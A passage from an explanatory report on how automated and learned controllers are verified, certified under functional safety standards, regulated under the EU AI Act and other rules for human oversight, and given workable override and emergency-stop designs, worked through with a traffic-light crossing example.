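The town can then decide whether the extra five seconds matter. If they do, an engineer can lower the limit to 115 seconds. But a checker produces a counterexample only when a property fails, so a specification that is too weak can pass without one. To expose the weakness, the engineer can have the checker search for the worst behaviour the specification still allows, such as the sequence in which the fewest cars get through from B.

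A table of cases works without any formal logic. A traffic engineer writes down the command they expect in each situation, and a computer adds what the controller would do:

| Cars on A | Cars on B | A green for | B red for | Expected | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 30 s | 35 s | Hold A | Hold A |
| 12 | 1 | 110 s | 115 s | Change to B | Change to B |
| 20 | 1 | 115 s | 120 s | Change to B | Change to B |
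| 0 | 0 | 10 s | 15 s | Hold A | Change to B |

The last row shows a problem that neither proof covers. When both roads are empty, A scores 0 and B scores 1.5, so the controller changes to B as soon as A has had its minimum green. It changes back 10 seconds after B turns green, and repeats this cycle all night. The weakness of the method is that somebody has to think to include the empty crossing in the table.

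Plain-language restatements are useful only if they match the formal specification. Miller and colleagues stored every requirement in English next to its formal version. All 281 fitted one of two patterns: "this is always true" or "if this is true now, that is true after the next step". They report that practising engineers accept this arrangement very well, but this is an impression, not a measurement of how well the engineers understand it. Because there are so few patterns, a program could generate the English from the formulas using fixed templates, which would be safer than letting a language model describe them freely.

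Engineers can check a free-form description by having someone translate it back into a formula without seeing the original. A solver can then search for situations that satisfy one formula but not the other. Suppose the specification limits B's red light to 125 seconds, and the description promises that no driver on B will wait longer than that. If B gets 10 seconds of green in every 135, the red light stays within its limit, but only five cars get through on each green. The sixth driver in a queue that forms just as the light turns red waits 260 seconds, until the second green. The town would have to decide whether to limit the red light or the driver's wait.

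## What do safety standards require before a controller is certified?

A solver can prove that a controller meets its specification, but a plant or an airline also needs evidence that the specification covers the dangerous situations and that the hardware will work when needed. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Its standards specify the evidence engineers must produce and who must check it. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries.

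These standards apply only to a controller's safety functions. In a chemical plant, an ordinary controller might hold a reactor at the right pressure while a separate protection system shuts off the heating if the pressure gets too high. If the two are independent, the plant can usually limit the full safety assessment to the protection system. The ordinary controller still affects the result of that assessment, because its failures determine how often the protection system has to act.

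### From a hazard to an integrity level

The work begins with a hazard analysis. A team that normally includes an operator goes through the plant section by section, asking what could go wrong, what would cause it and how bad it would be. The operator needs no programming knowledge for this.

Suppose the team finds that the pressure controller could stick with the heating on, that this might happen once in ten years, and that the vessel would then burst unless something intervened. The company tolerates a burst vessel no more than once in 5,000 years. The protection system may therefore fail at most once in every 500 times that the plant needs it:

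(1 / 5,000) ÷ (1 / 10) = 1 / 500

This number determines the safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61508 has four levels, with one set of targets for functions that the plant needs at most once a year and another for those that work more often or continuously:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if frequent or continuous |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
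| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The pressure shutdown needs SIL 2. If the plant installed a learned pressure controller that failed once a year, the shutdown could fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which requires SIL 3. IEC 61511 also limits how reliable a company can claim its controller is. Unless engineers develop an ordinary controller to the safety standards, they may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

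The team can also include the operator's response in its calculation. Teams commonly assume that an operator with a clear alarm and enough time fails to respond one time in ten. The shutdown could then fail once in 50 demands, and SIL 1 would be enough. If the alarm is confusing or comes too late, the plant will have chosen a weaker shutdown because it relied on an override that won't happen.

Meeting the target depends on maintenance as well as design. For a simple shutdown whose faults stay hidden until somebody tests it, the average chance of failure is roughly

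λT / 2

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous faults and T is the time between tests. With 0.004 faults a year and a test every year, the result is 0.002, which is exactly the 1 in 500 that the reactor needs. If the plant starts testing every five years instead, the chance rises to 0.01, although nobody has touched the program.

### Required methods for software

IEC 61508 uses calculated failure rates mainly for hardware, because software doesn't wear out. If a program mishandles a pressure of exactly 40 bar, it will do so every time, and no failure rate measured on a test bench describes that well. For mistakes in design and software, the standard prescribes methods that become more demanding as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises. For example, it recommends tests that exercise every branch of the program at SIL 1 and 2, and "highly recommends" them at SIL 3 and 4. Engineers who leave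 out a highly recommended method have to justify the decision to the assessor.

They must also be able to trace each safety requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests of that code. At the crossing of roads A and B, the hazard is that drivers lose patience and run the red light. The requirement is that no road stays red for more than 125 seconds. The code that fulfils it sets the 120-second limit, and the test uses a long queue on A and one car on B.

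Tracing from code back to requirements can reveal code that no requirement calls for. For instance, SignalClaw's evolved rule includes a line that adds points for traffic beyond the lights, but the rule's description doesn't mention it. An engineer tracing that line would have to find a requirement for it, write one, or delete the line.

Traceability can't make up for bad requirements. Lempia and Miller cite research in which requirements errors were the kind most likely to affect the safety of such systems, and another study in which correcting one after delivery cost 100 to 200 times as much as correcting it during requirements analysis. Their own survey showed that most engineers in the aviation industry wrote requirements as English text, tables and diagrams, and that people still had many questions about managing requirements 16 years after the publication of DO-178B, the aircraft software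 standard of the time.

An independent assessor then examines the evidence. At SIL 1 the assessor can be another person in the company, but SIL 4 requires a separate organisation. After approval, engineers must analyse the effects of every proposed change and repeat the work it affects. If the town raised the weight on waiting time from a tenth to a fifth, they would have to check the queue on A again, but the proof of the 125-second limit would still hold.

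### Why ladder logic gets lighter treatment

IEC 61511 distinguishes limited-variability languages from full-variability ones. A limited-variability language lets engineers combine ready-made functions, such as timers and comparisons, within a narrow range of uses. Ladder diagrams and function block diagrams are typical examples. General-purpose languages such as C are full-variability. Structured text is harder to classify because it allows loops and complex calculations, so manufacturers often treat it as full-variability unless they restrict it.

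A plant engineer who writes a shutdown program in a limited-variability language, such as ladder logic, can follow the shorter software requirements in IEC 61511, up to SIL 3. If the engineer writes it in C, the full software part of IEC 61508 applies. The requirements differ mainly because the supplier of the limited-variability language has already had its timer and comparison functions assessed, along with the software that runs them. The engineer has to show that the functions are combined correctly, but doesn't have to prove that each one works. The language also allows fewer kinds of error, since a ladder program normally can't overwrite an arbitrary part of the computer's memory.

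IEC 61511 also describes these languages as designed for people in the process sector to understand, and as corresponding closely to the functions the plant needs. This is the closest these standards come to requiring readable logic. However, the standard assumes that plant staff understand the language and does not require anyone to test whether they do. A technician can still miss a lower rung that overwrites an upper one, and a program with thousands of rungs falls in the same category as one with five.

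The category can also include programs that nobody can read. An engineer could build the small neural network at the crossing from multiply, add and compare blocks, producing a function block diagram with 4,610 unexplained numbers. An assessor could object that the diagram doesn't correspond closely to any function of the crossing, but the choice of language alone wouldn't rule it out.

### Aircraft, railways and cars

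DO-178C, the current standard for aircraft software, has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could contribute to the loss of the aircraft, to E, for software with no effect on safety. It sets objectives rather than a failure rate for the software, with 71 at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. The standard has no reduced set of objectives for software written in ladder logic.

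One level A objective concerns conditions with several parts. The tests must show that each part can change the outcome by itself, while the other parts stay the same. The crossing rule has the form "(a and b) or c", where a means that B's score is higher than A's, b means that A has had green for at least 10 seconds, and c means that B has been red for 120 seconds. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Cars on A | Cars on B | A green for | B red for | a | b | c | Outcome |
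|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 110 s | 115 s | T | T | F | Change to B |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 30 s | 35 s | F | T | F | Hold A |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 5 s | 10 s | T | F | F | Hold A |
| 4 | 20 | 1 | 115 s | 120 s | F | T | T | Change to B |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in a, tests 1 and 3 only in b, and tests 2 and 4 only in c. The outcome changes within each pair, so each part affects it. Testing every combination would take eight tests. A condition with ten independent parts needs at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to test every combination.

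If a programmer typed "or" instead of "and", test 2 would fail. But all four tests would still pass if the programmer set the minimum green to 20 seconds instead of 10, which is why DO-178C also calls for tests at the boundaries of each range. Full coverage also wouldn't lead anyone to test the empty crossing, where the lights change back and forth all night, because that case has the same pattern as test 1 (a and b true, c false). Coverage shows which parts of the existing logic the tests have exercised, so it can't reveal a missing requirement.

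Measuring coverage is a good way to find code that never runs, though. If engineers at the steel mill had measured it over complete rolling jobs, they would have seen that the "conservative" branch was untested, and they would have had to explain or remove it.

Railway software in Europe follows EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023. Like the general standard, EN 50716 uses SILs, but it sets out in more detail which roles one person may combine. For example, the programmer of a high-integrity function may not also validate it. EN 50716 also has separate requirements for configuration data. A supplier can develop one signalling program for many stations and load each station's track layout as data, and a mistake in that data can be as dangerous as one in the program.

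ISO 26262, the standard for cars, makes the driver part of the calculation. Engineers rate severity (S) from 1 to 3, exposure to the situation (E) from 1 to 4, and controllability (C) from 1 to 3, where 3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. The standard gives the resulting level in a table, which a simple sum reproduces:

S + E + C = 10 → level D, 9 → C, 8 → B, 7 → A

Lower sums of the three ratings require no special safety level. A steering fault with the highest value on all three ratings gets level D, the strictest. If at least 90% of drivers could correct the fault, its controllability rating falls to 2 and the required level drops to C. If at least 99% could, the level drops to B. Overestimating how well drivers can take over therefore also weakens the software requirements.

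### Does the operator have to be able to read the logic?

None of these standards requires that an operator be able to read a controller's program. IEC 61508 does require documents to be easy for their users to understand, and IEC 61511 applies the same principle to the safety specification. Under these rules, a technician who repairs a shutdown system could reasonably claim a right to a readable printout of its logic, but an operator who only watches its alarms has a weaker claim.

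The requirements for operators concern displays, controls and training. Under IEC 61511, a plant must show operators, where its safety functions require it, when a protective action has occurred, when someone has bypassed a function and when a sensor or valve has failed. It must normally also provide a manual shutdown control, such as a push button, that works without the protection system's computer.

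Training has to cover the hazard, the values at which the system acts and what it does at those values. Operators must also learn when to use the bypasses and manual switches, and how to respond to alarms about the protection system itself. An operator who knows all this knows practically the whole rule for a shutdown that closes a valve at 40 bar, but a learned policy may have no such values to teach.

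Aviation rules come closer to simulatability. DO-178C does not cover what pilots can read, but the certification rules for large airliners require equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously where the crew's tasks are concerned, and to let the crew intervene suitably. Manufacturers can demonstrate this with pilots in a simulator, without showing them any code. Railway suppliers list the conditions under which their equipment is safe, and the railway turns these into rules for its staff. ISO 26262 requires engineers who rely on a driver's action to specify that action and give the driver the means to carry it out.

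In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, puts explanations for developers and investigators under AI assurance, and explanations for people using the system under human factors. In a later outline of its approach, EASA (2026) lists training, alerting, override and recovery as parts of human oversight and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations, but it does not ask for logic that operators can read.

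### Why learned policies fit badly

Aviation software standards are based on two assumptions: people design software for other people to understand, and they can trace the source code to requirements. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing a machine-learning standard for aviation, neither assumption holds for learned models. People can't directly understand a complex model, and they can't trace the details that training produces directly to what the system is supposed to do.

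Engineers can still write requirements for the whole network at the crossing, such as a limit on delay, but they can't give the reason for any one of its 4,610 numbers. Railway configuration data also consists of many values, but an engineer can compare each one with the track. An engineer can't compare a weight of 0.37 with anything at the crossing.

Coverage tests also lose most of their value for a neural network, because its program mainly repeats the same multiplications and additions. A handful of tests can execute every line while showing little about how the network behaves in most traffic situations. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that regulators also have to assess the training data, and engineers have to establish where the model stops being reliable. In finding those limits, rare weather or incomplete sensor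 data can matter more than average accuracy.

Retraining is a change like any other, but its effects are hard to limit to one part of the controller. When an engineer edits a threshold in a ladder program, engineers can often show by analysis which functions stay the same. Retraining may alter every number in the network, including those that worked well for last year's traffic, so engineers have to repeat most of the tests.

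Unpredictability is a weaker objection. The committee's draft covers only models that no longer learn once they are in service, and engineers can build such a model to give the same answer to the same inputs every time. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page for the European half of the committee, nevertheless describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". IEC 61508 recommends against using "artificial intelligence" to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but this isn't a general ban on machine learning.

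### Standards for machine learning

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as TR 5469, is the general report on AI and functional safety. It covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. The 120-second limit around a neural network is an example of the second case. The report describes methods and risks but sets no requirements.

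ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part successor, is meant to add requirements. ISO/IEC registered the part containing them as a project in May 2024. According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, the second part provides guidance and the third contains examples. The third was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the vote on it on 11 April 2026, so the series was incomplete then.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for cars in December 2024. It complements ISO 26262 with a safety process for AI. The process includes managing data sets, building an argument that the system is safe, and monitoring the system in use. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard, but must later review it.

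The aviation standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, is still a draft. EUROCAE now aims to publish it by 31 December 2026, after earlier targets of the end of 2025 and June 2026. The version the two bodies presented excludes the two most critical software levels, A and B. It covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only if training ends before the system goes into service. Reinforcement learning is left for a second issue. The first issue also leaves out human factors, which the committee is covering in a separate report, so it will not specify what pilots need to understand.

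EASA's proposals and draft guidance do not yet give manufacturers a finished set of rules for a learned flight controller. The agency published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period ended in March and that the proposal was awaiting the agency's responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA has also drafted guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules) and operations where the human may be remote or absent, and it accepted comments on that draft until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

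### Would readable code pass more easily?

Distilling a learned policy into readable code removes some of the obstacles to certification, because engineers can then measure the code's coverage, prove limits on its commands and see what a change affects. EASA reports that aviation's safety standards have already pushed some applicants towards knowledge-based AI.

Code written by an AI tool may also be certifiable. EASA considers that the tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A language model could then write a shutdown rule, and engineers could certify the rule instead of the model. Full verification is difficult, however, since Siboni and colleagues' audit tool produced false proofs for 63 controllers.

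Distillation doesn't supply the missing requirements. VIPER's tree with 769 nodes has 385 end points, so 385 tests can reach all of them, but an engineer needs to know the right command to judge each test. If that command comes from the neural network that the tree copied, the tests show only that the copy is accurate. SignalClaw's threshold of five waiting vehicles has the same problem, because the only reason for it is that the rule did well in simulation. The TCAS II team couldn't recover the reasons for its software after 15 years, and an evolved program lacks such reasons from the start.

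DO-178C allows requirements that don't come directly from a higher-level one, provided that engineers explain why they exist and check their effect on safety. An assessor might accept the threshold of five as a tuning value if other code guarantees safe limits. If someone noticed that the rule suddenly loses points when a sixth car arrives, the assessor would find that harder to accept.

None of the papers on distilled or evolved controllers discussed so far reports an independent functional-safety assessment of one, so we don't know whether readable code would save assessors time or help them find more faults. A useful trial would give assessors the same controller as a network and as distilled code, with known faults in both. It should also repeat the distillation after retraining. If a small change in the data produces a completely different tree, readable code would lose much of its advantage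 for controlling changes.

For now, it is usually easier to keep the learned policy outside the safety function. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, examines this kind of protection during operation, but also calls for new standards and certification processes. At the crossing, the assessor would then approve only the changeover, the minimum green and the 120-second limit. The town would still need an operator to notice when B's queue keeps growing.

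## What does the law require of human oversight?

An assessor who approves only the 120-second limit does not check whether anyone in the town can switch off the learned policy behind it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, addresses this directly. It places duties on the company that supplies an AI system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). At the crossing of roads A and B, the town would be the deployer and would assign oversight to someone in its control room. In the Act, "operator" refers to companies and organisations such as providers and deployers.

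The strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems. A controller can be high-risk because it is a safety component of critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2) or part of a product covered by its own EU safety law, such as a lift.

### When is a controller a safety component?

Point 2 covers safety components in the running of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the Act's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or optimisation do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

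The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page puts AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights in scope, even though a supplier could say that the neural network at the crossing only reduces delay. For a similar system, the page lists blocked ambulances and accidents at busy junctions among the possible results of a malfunction. Software that analyses traffic flow without changing anything is out of scope.

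The supplier could find a counterargument on the same page, which excludes AI that forecasts electricity demand to optimise the grid, because other equipment handles the core safety functions. At the crossing, the changeover, the minimum green and the 120-second limit are also outside the network. The supplier could therefore claim that a failure would only lengthen queues, although longer queues could delay an ambulance.

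Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. A system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges is in scope, even though the Commission notes that the bridge can be managed without it, for example with an emergency button. Traffic-flow analysis is out of scope partly because traffic systems can work without it. Detecting anomalies in grid data is in scope if it supports decisions about load, stability or shutdown, but out of scope if it flags anomalies for a human operator to check, and many control-room tools do both.

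Adding an operator does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because the Commission's draft guidelines classify systems by their intended purpose, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

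The Act does not cover a controller that people wrote entirely by hand, however dangerous it is. The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires an AI system to infer from its input how to produce its output, and a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) excludes systems that use only rules written by people. The original formula at the crossing is therefore exempt. SignalClaw's rule is harder to classify because it runs like a hand-written program but a language model wrote it. Readability alone would not exempt it, since the Omnibus's new list of AI types includes symbolic AI and expert systems.

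### Instructions, abilities and competent people

The three articles that matter most to the person in the control room are *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*, all published by the European Commission.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
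- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

These abilities do not include reading the program. An operator who cannot calculate when B will overtake A may still correctly interpret a display that reads "next green: B". A stop button that only turned off the lamps at a busy crossing would be hard to defend, because drivers would arrive with no signal. The button would have to complete the changeover and then put the lights into a fallback state (the condition a system enters when its controller fails or someone switches it off), such as flashing red lights or a fixed-time plan.

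Article 13 requires clear instructions that the deployer can understand. They must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that make it dangerous or less accurate, the oversight measures and the necessary maintenance. If the provider knows that snow makes the detectors miscount, it must include that in the instructions. According to a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties, deployers should be able to understand how the system works. The article itself requires only enough transparency for them to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

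Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The town must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator who has to ask the supplier's permission before switching off the policy would hardly have that authority. If the town has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

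The logging rules do not specify which traffic measurements to record. A log of lamp colours without car counts might therefore satisfy a lenient regulator, even though nobody could use it to explain yesterday's wait on B. The driver who waited also has no right to an explanation under the Act, because Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure.

The Omnibus weakened a separate duty on AI literacy, which applies to all AI systems. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's learning, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For high-risk systems, the stricter competence requirement in Article 26 still applies.

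Providers of infrastructure controllers normally assess their own compliance. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. A regulator can still investigate a signal controller later, but no independent assessor has to test its stop button before a town buys it.

### When the duties begin

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. They postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to start applying that August:

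| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems, including infrastructure controllers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus applies this exemption to each type and model, so a private water company could buy an unchanged older model in 2029 and remain exempt. A town's traffic department, as a public authority, would have until 2030 to comply. The amendments do not settle whether retraining a neural network on new traffic counts as a significant change.

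The lawmakers cited missing standards and late national authorities as reasons for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Without one, each provider must work out for itself what "effectively" or "proportionate" means for a stop button. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the secrecy of the standards-writing process is also disputed. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another extension if the standards are late again.

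### Aircraft, trains and cars

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply directly to AI safety components of aircraft, trains and cars, because these products fall under Section B of Annex I and are governed by their own sector's laws. When the Commission writes new rules for these sectors, it must take into account the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. The Omnibus extended this duty to more parts of aviation law. The Commission only has to take the requirements into account, so it can adapt Article 14 to a cockpit, and the duty does not cover Article 26. A roadside signal controller can therefore fall under the AI Act while an automated car at the same junction falls under vehicle law.

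UN Regulation No. 157, which the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom apply, has the most specific rules on handing control of an automated vehicle to a person. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads, and since amendments in 2022 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h. The system must check that the driver is present and able to take over. When it reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, an escalating request to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began, by which point a car at 130 km/h has travelled about 360 metres.

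The driver can override the system by steering, braking or accelerating, but the system may reduce or suppress an input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision. The car must record the time of each activation, transition demand and override, which helps investigators establish whether the driver or the system was in control.

UN Regulation No. 171 covers assistance systems that steer and brake while the driver remains responsible, and it requires them to monitor whether the driver is paying attention. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, including ones that need no driver.

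### Stopping and recording machines

The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect AI Act rules, including those on human oversight and logs. Until specific machinery standards exist, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and its rules on stopping are much more concrete than those in Article 14. Most machines need an emergency stop that people can see clearly and reach quickly. It must work in every operating mode and stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. A steel mill would need such a stop whether its controller used a neural network or simple ladder logic.

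The regulation also requires manufacturers to make it possible to keep a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years. For control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour, data on the safety system's decisions must be available for one year. But these records exist only to prove compliance when an authority asks, so the regulation gives the mill's operators no right to see them.

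### The United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 14. A company that lets a neural network run its pumps or switches does not, for that reason alone, have to provide a display, an override or a trained overseer. Some industries have older rules that require parts of this for any controller:

- Gas pipeline companies must define the authority of control-room staff, whom the rules call "controllers". At least once a year, they must also test a communication plan for operating the pipeline manually.
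- Plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals must have emergency shutdown procedures and assign the shutdown to qualified operators.
- Companies that run the high-voltage grid must staff their control desks with certified operators.
- Water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their automated systems and prepare an emergency response plan.

None of these rules requires anyone to understand a learned policy. Federal agencies have stricter instructions for their own AI. Memorandum M-25-21 (2025), from the White House budget office, requires human oversight and intervention for high-impact uses where practicable and a fail-safe where appropriate. It could apply to a federal dam but not to a city's traffic lights.

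Most state AI laws concern either decisions about people, such as hiring, or the developers of the largest models. Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) applies more directly to automated controllers. It requires a risk management policy from anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure.

US federal vehicle standards have no equivalent of the UN's 10-second rule. The US does not apply the UN regulations, and manufacturers certify their own cars.

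### A readable program and an opaque one

Suppose the town can choose between two high-risk controllers for the crossing. One uses a short evolved program that a trained operator can follow, but switching it off requires sending a technician with a cabinet key, which takes 40 minutes. The other uses the neural network with 4,610 numbers, but a button in the control room switches the crossing to a fixed-time plan, and staff test the button every month.

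| Ability | Readable program, no usable stop | Neural network, good stop |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and notice anomalies | Yes, with current measurements | Only with good test results and a display of queues |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Depends on training | Depends on training |
| Interpret the output | Yes | Yes, if the display is clear |
| Disregard or override the output | Not in time | Yes |
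| Stop in a safe state | Not in time | Yes |

The readable program probably fails Article 14 because it has no remote stop. Its supplier could argue that a remote stop is not "proportionate" because the 120-second limit already protects drivers, but that limit doesn't help an ambulance that needs a green light immediately.

The neural network could meet the legal requirement, but the button alone would not be enough. If the network gave B only 10 seconds of green in every 135, an operator without a queue display might not know that anything was wrong. The supplier would have to show the queues, explain what traffic the network was tested on, and give the operator some way to recognise when current traffic falls outside those conditions.

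The readable program is easier to repair than the network, because Article 14 allows the provider to specify an oversight measure for the deployer to implement, such as a remote switch that the town installs. No measure that simple would let an operator follow the network's calculations.

If people had written the readable program entirely by hand, the AI Act would not require a way to stop it, even though the risk to the ambulance would be the same. No court has applied Article 14 to a controller, because the article's duties have not yet taken effect.

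### Protection for the public or blame for the operator?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies on human oversight. Green argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies give governments a false sense of security about flawed algorithms. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify that use and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review the evidence.

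Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator a "moral crumple zone" because, after an accident, a person with little real control can absorb the blame for a whole system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* adds that blaming the person who made the final decision may be unfair and may keep anyone from repairing the system.

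A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits her description well. An Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was not watching the road. Federal investigators criticised both the driver and Uber's safety practices, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The AI Act places its oversight duties on organisations, not on the individual overseer. If the supplier provides no usable way to stop the system, or the town assigns an untrained person to oversee it, the operator can cite Article 14 or Article 26 respectively. This would help in a dispute, but the Act does not protect operators from dismissal or prosecution under national law.

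Another reply is that the policies Green surveyed concern government algorithms, many of which inform decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant. A judge may never learn that a particular recommendation was wrong, whereas a waterworks operator can see a tank running low and often has time to start a pump. This reply is fair for slow, visible processes, but it does not apply to the driver of an automated car who has 10 seconds to understand the traffic.

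Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, so a supplier might try to comply with a paragraph in the manual. But the Straits Times column warns that people tend to trust machines even after being told not to. It cites an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. It also gives some evidence from aviation that training can help, saying that pilots are taught how automation works and fails and are encouraged to fly by hand sometimes.

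Green's demand for evidence would be a stronger safeguard. The town could simulate a fault in which B gets too little green time, then measure how long operators take to notice and switch to the fixed-time plan. Article 14 does not explicitly require such a test, but a court or a future standard could interpret "effective" oversight as requiring one.

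## How is a workable override designed?

Article 14 mentions a stop button, but stopping everything is often the wrong response. An ambulance at the crossing needs a green light on road B, and a tank that is about to overflow needs its outlet pump to keep running. Engineers can choose among at least six kinds of override:

| Override | What it acts on | Does it need the controller's software? | How the controller takes over again |
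|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Power to motors and other moving parts | No, if it has its own circuit or safety computer | Somebody resets the stop, then gives a separate start command |
| Switch to manual | The source of the commands | Only if manual commands pass through the controller | It starts from the operator's last command |
| Limits on commands | How large, fast or late a command may be | No, if a separate device applies them | The operator widens the limits in steps |
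| Veto | One command, before it takes effect | Yes, because the controller has to announce the command and wait | It calculates a new command from current measurements |
| Forced fallback state | The whole control policy, which a simple plan replaces | No, if a separate device stores the plan | It waits for a safe point, such as the end of a changeover |
| Priority for a protected user | The order in which the controller serves people | Usually, because the priority rule is part of the program | It completes the minimum green and the changeover first |

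An override that depends on the controller's software may fail when that software fails. For example, an on-screen "manual" button does nothing if the program that reads it has frozen. Technicians can find such dependencies during a planned closure by switching off the controller's computer and trying each override.

Designers of a veto also have to decide what happens if the operator doesn't answer, and how long a veto lasts. A command that goes ahead after ten seconds of silence gives much weaker protection than one that waits for approval. If an operator at the crossing vetoes a change to B and the queues stay the same, the controller will order the same change again at its next calculation.

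An override should cancel commands that the controller has already sent but that haven't yet run, which are easy to forget. Suppose the controller told a pumping station at midnight to start a pump at 2 a.m. If an operator switches to manual at 1 a.m. and the switch doesn't cancel that command, the pump may still start an hour later. *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a 2026 guest column in Water Online, states this requirement in its title.

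### Emergency stops

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the standard for emergency stops. Like the EU's Machinery Regulation, it requires a stop that works in every operating mode and a reset that doesn't start the machine. A single human action must trigger the stop, which then overrides all other functions until somebody resets it by hand. The stop must not impair protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

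The most useful requirement for a non-specialist is that nobody should have to consider the effects before pressing the stop button. Designers must work those out in advance, including whether the stop cuts the power immediately (category 0) or brakes the machine under power and then cuts it (category 1). A heavy roller that would coast for a minute without power probably needs category 1.

Designers also choose which equipment each button stops. A button that stopped every pump around a tank would stop the outlet pump, while water might keep flowing in by gravity. ISO allows separate stop zones when stopping everything would create new hazards, but people must be able to tell at the button which zone it stops.

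An emergency stop can use software, as long as that software is separate from the ordinary controller's. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, part of a manual for a safety computer, requires the stop command to have priority over all others in every cycle. The manual also lets engineers choose whether the stop function restarts automatically when somebody releases the button. If they choose automatic restart, an auditor should check that something else keeps the machine from starting.

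### Handing control back

Many valve controllers calculate their command from the current error and a memory of past errors. For a tank's inlet valve, the rule might be:

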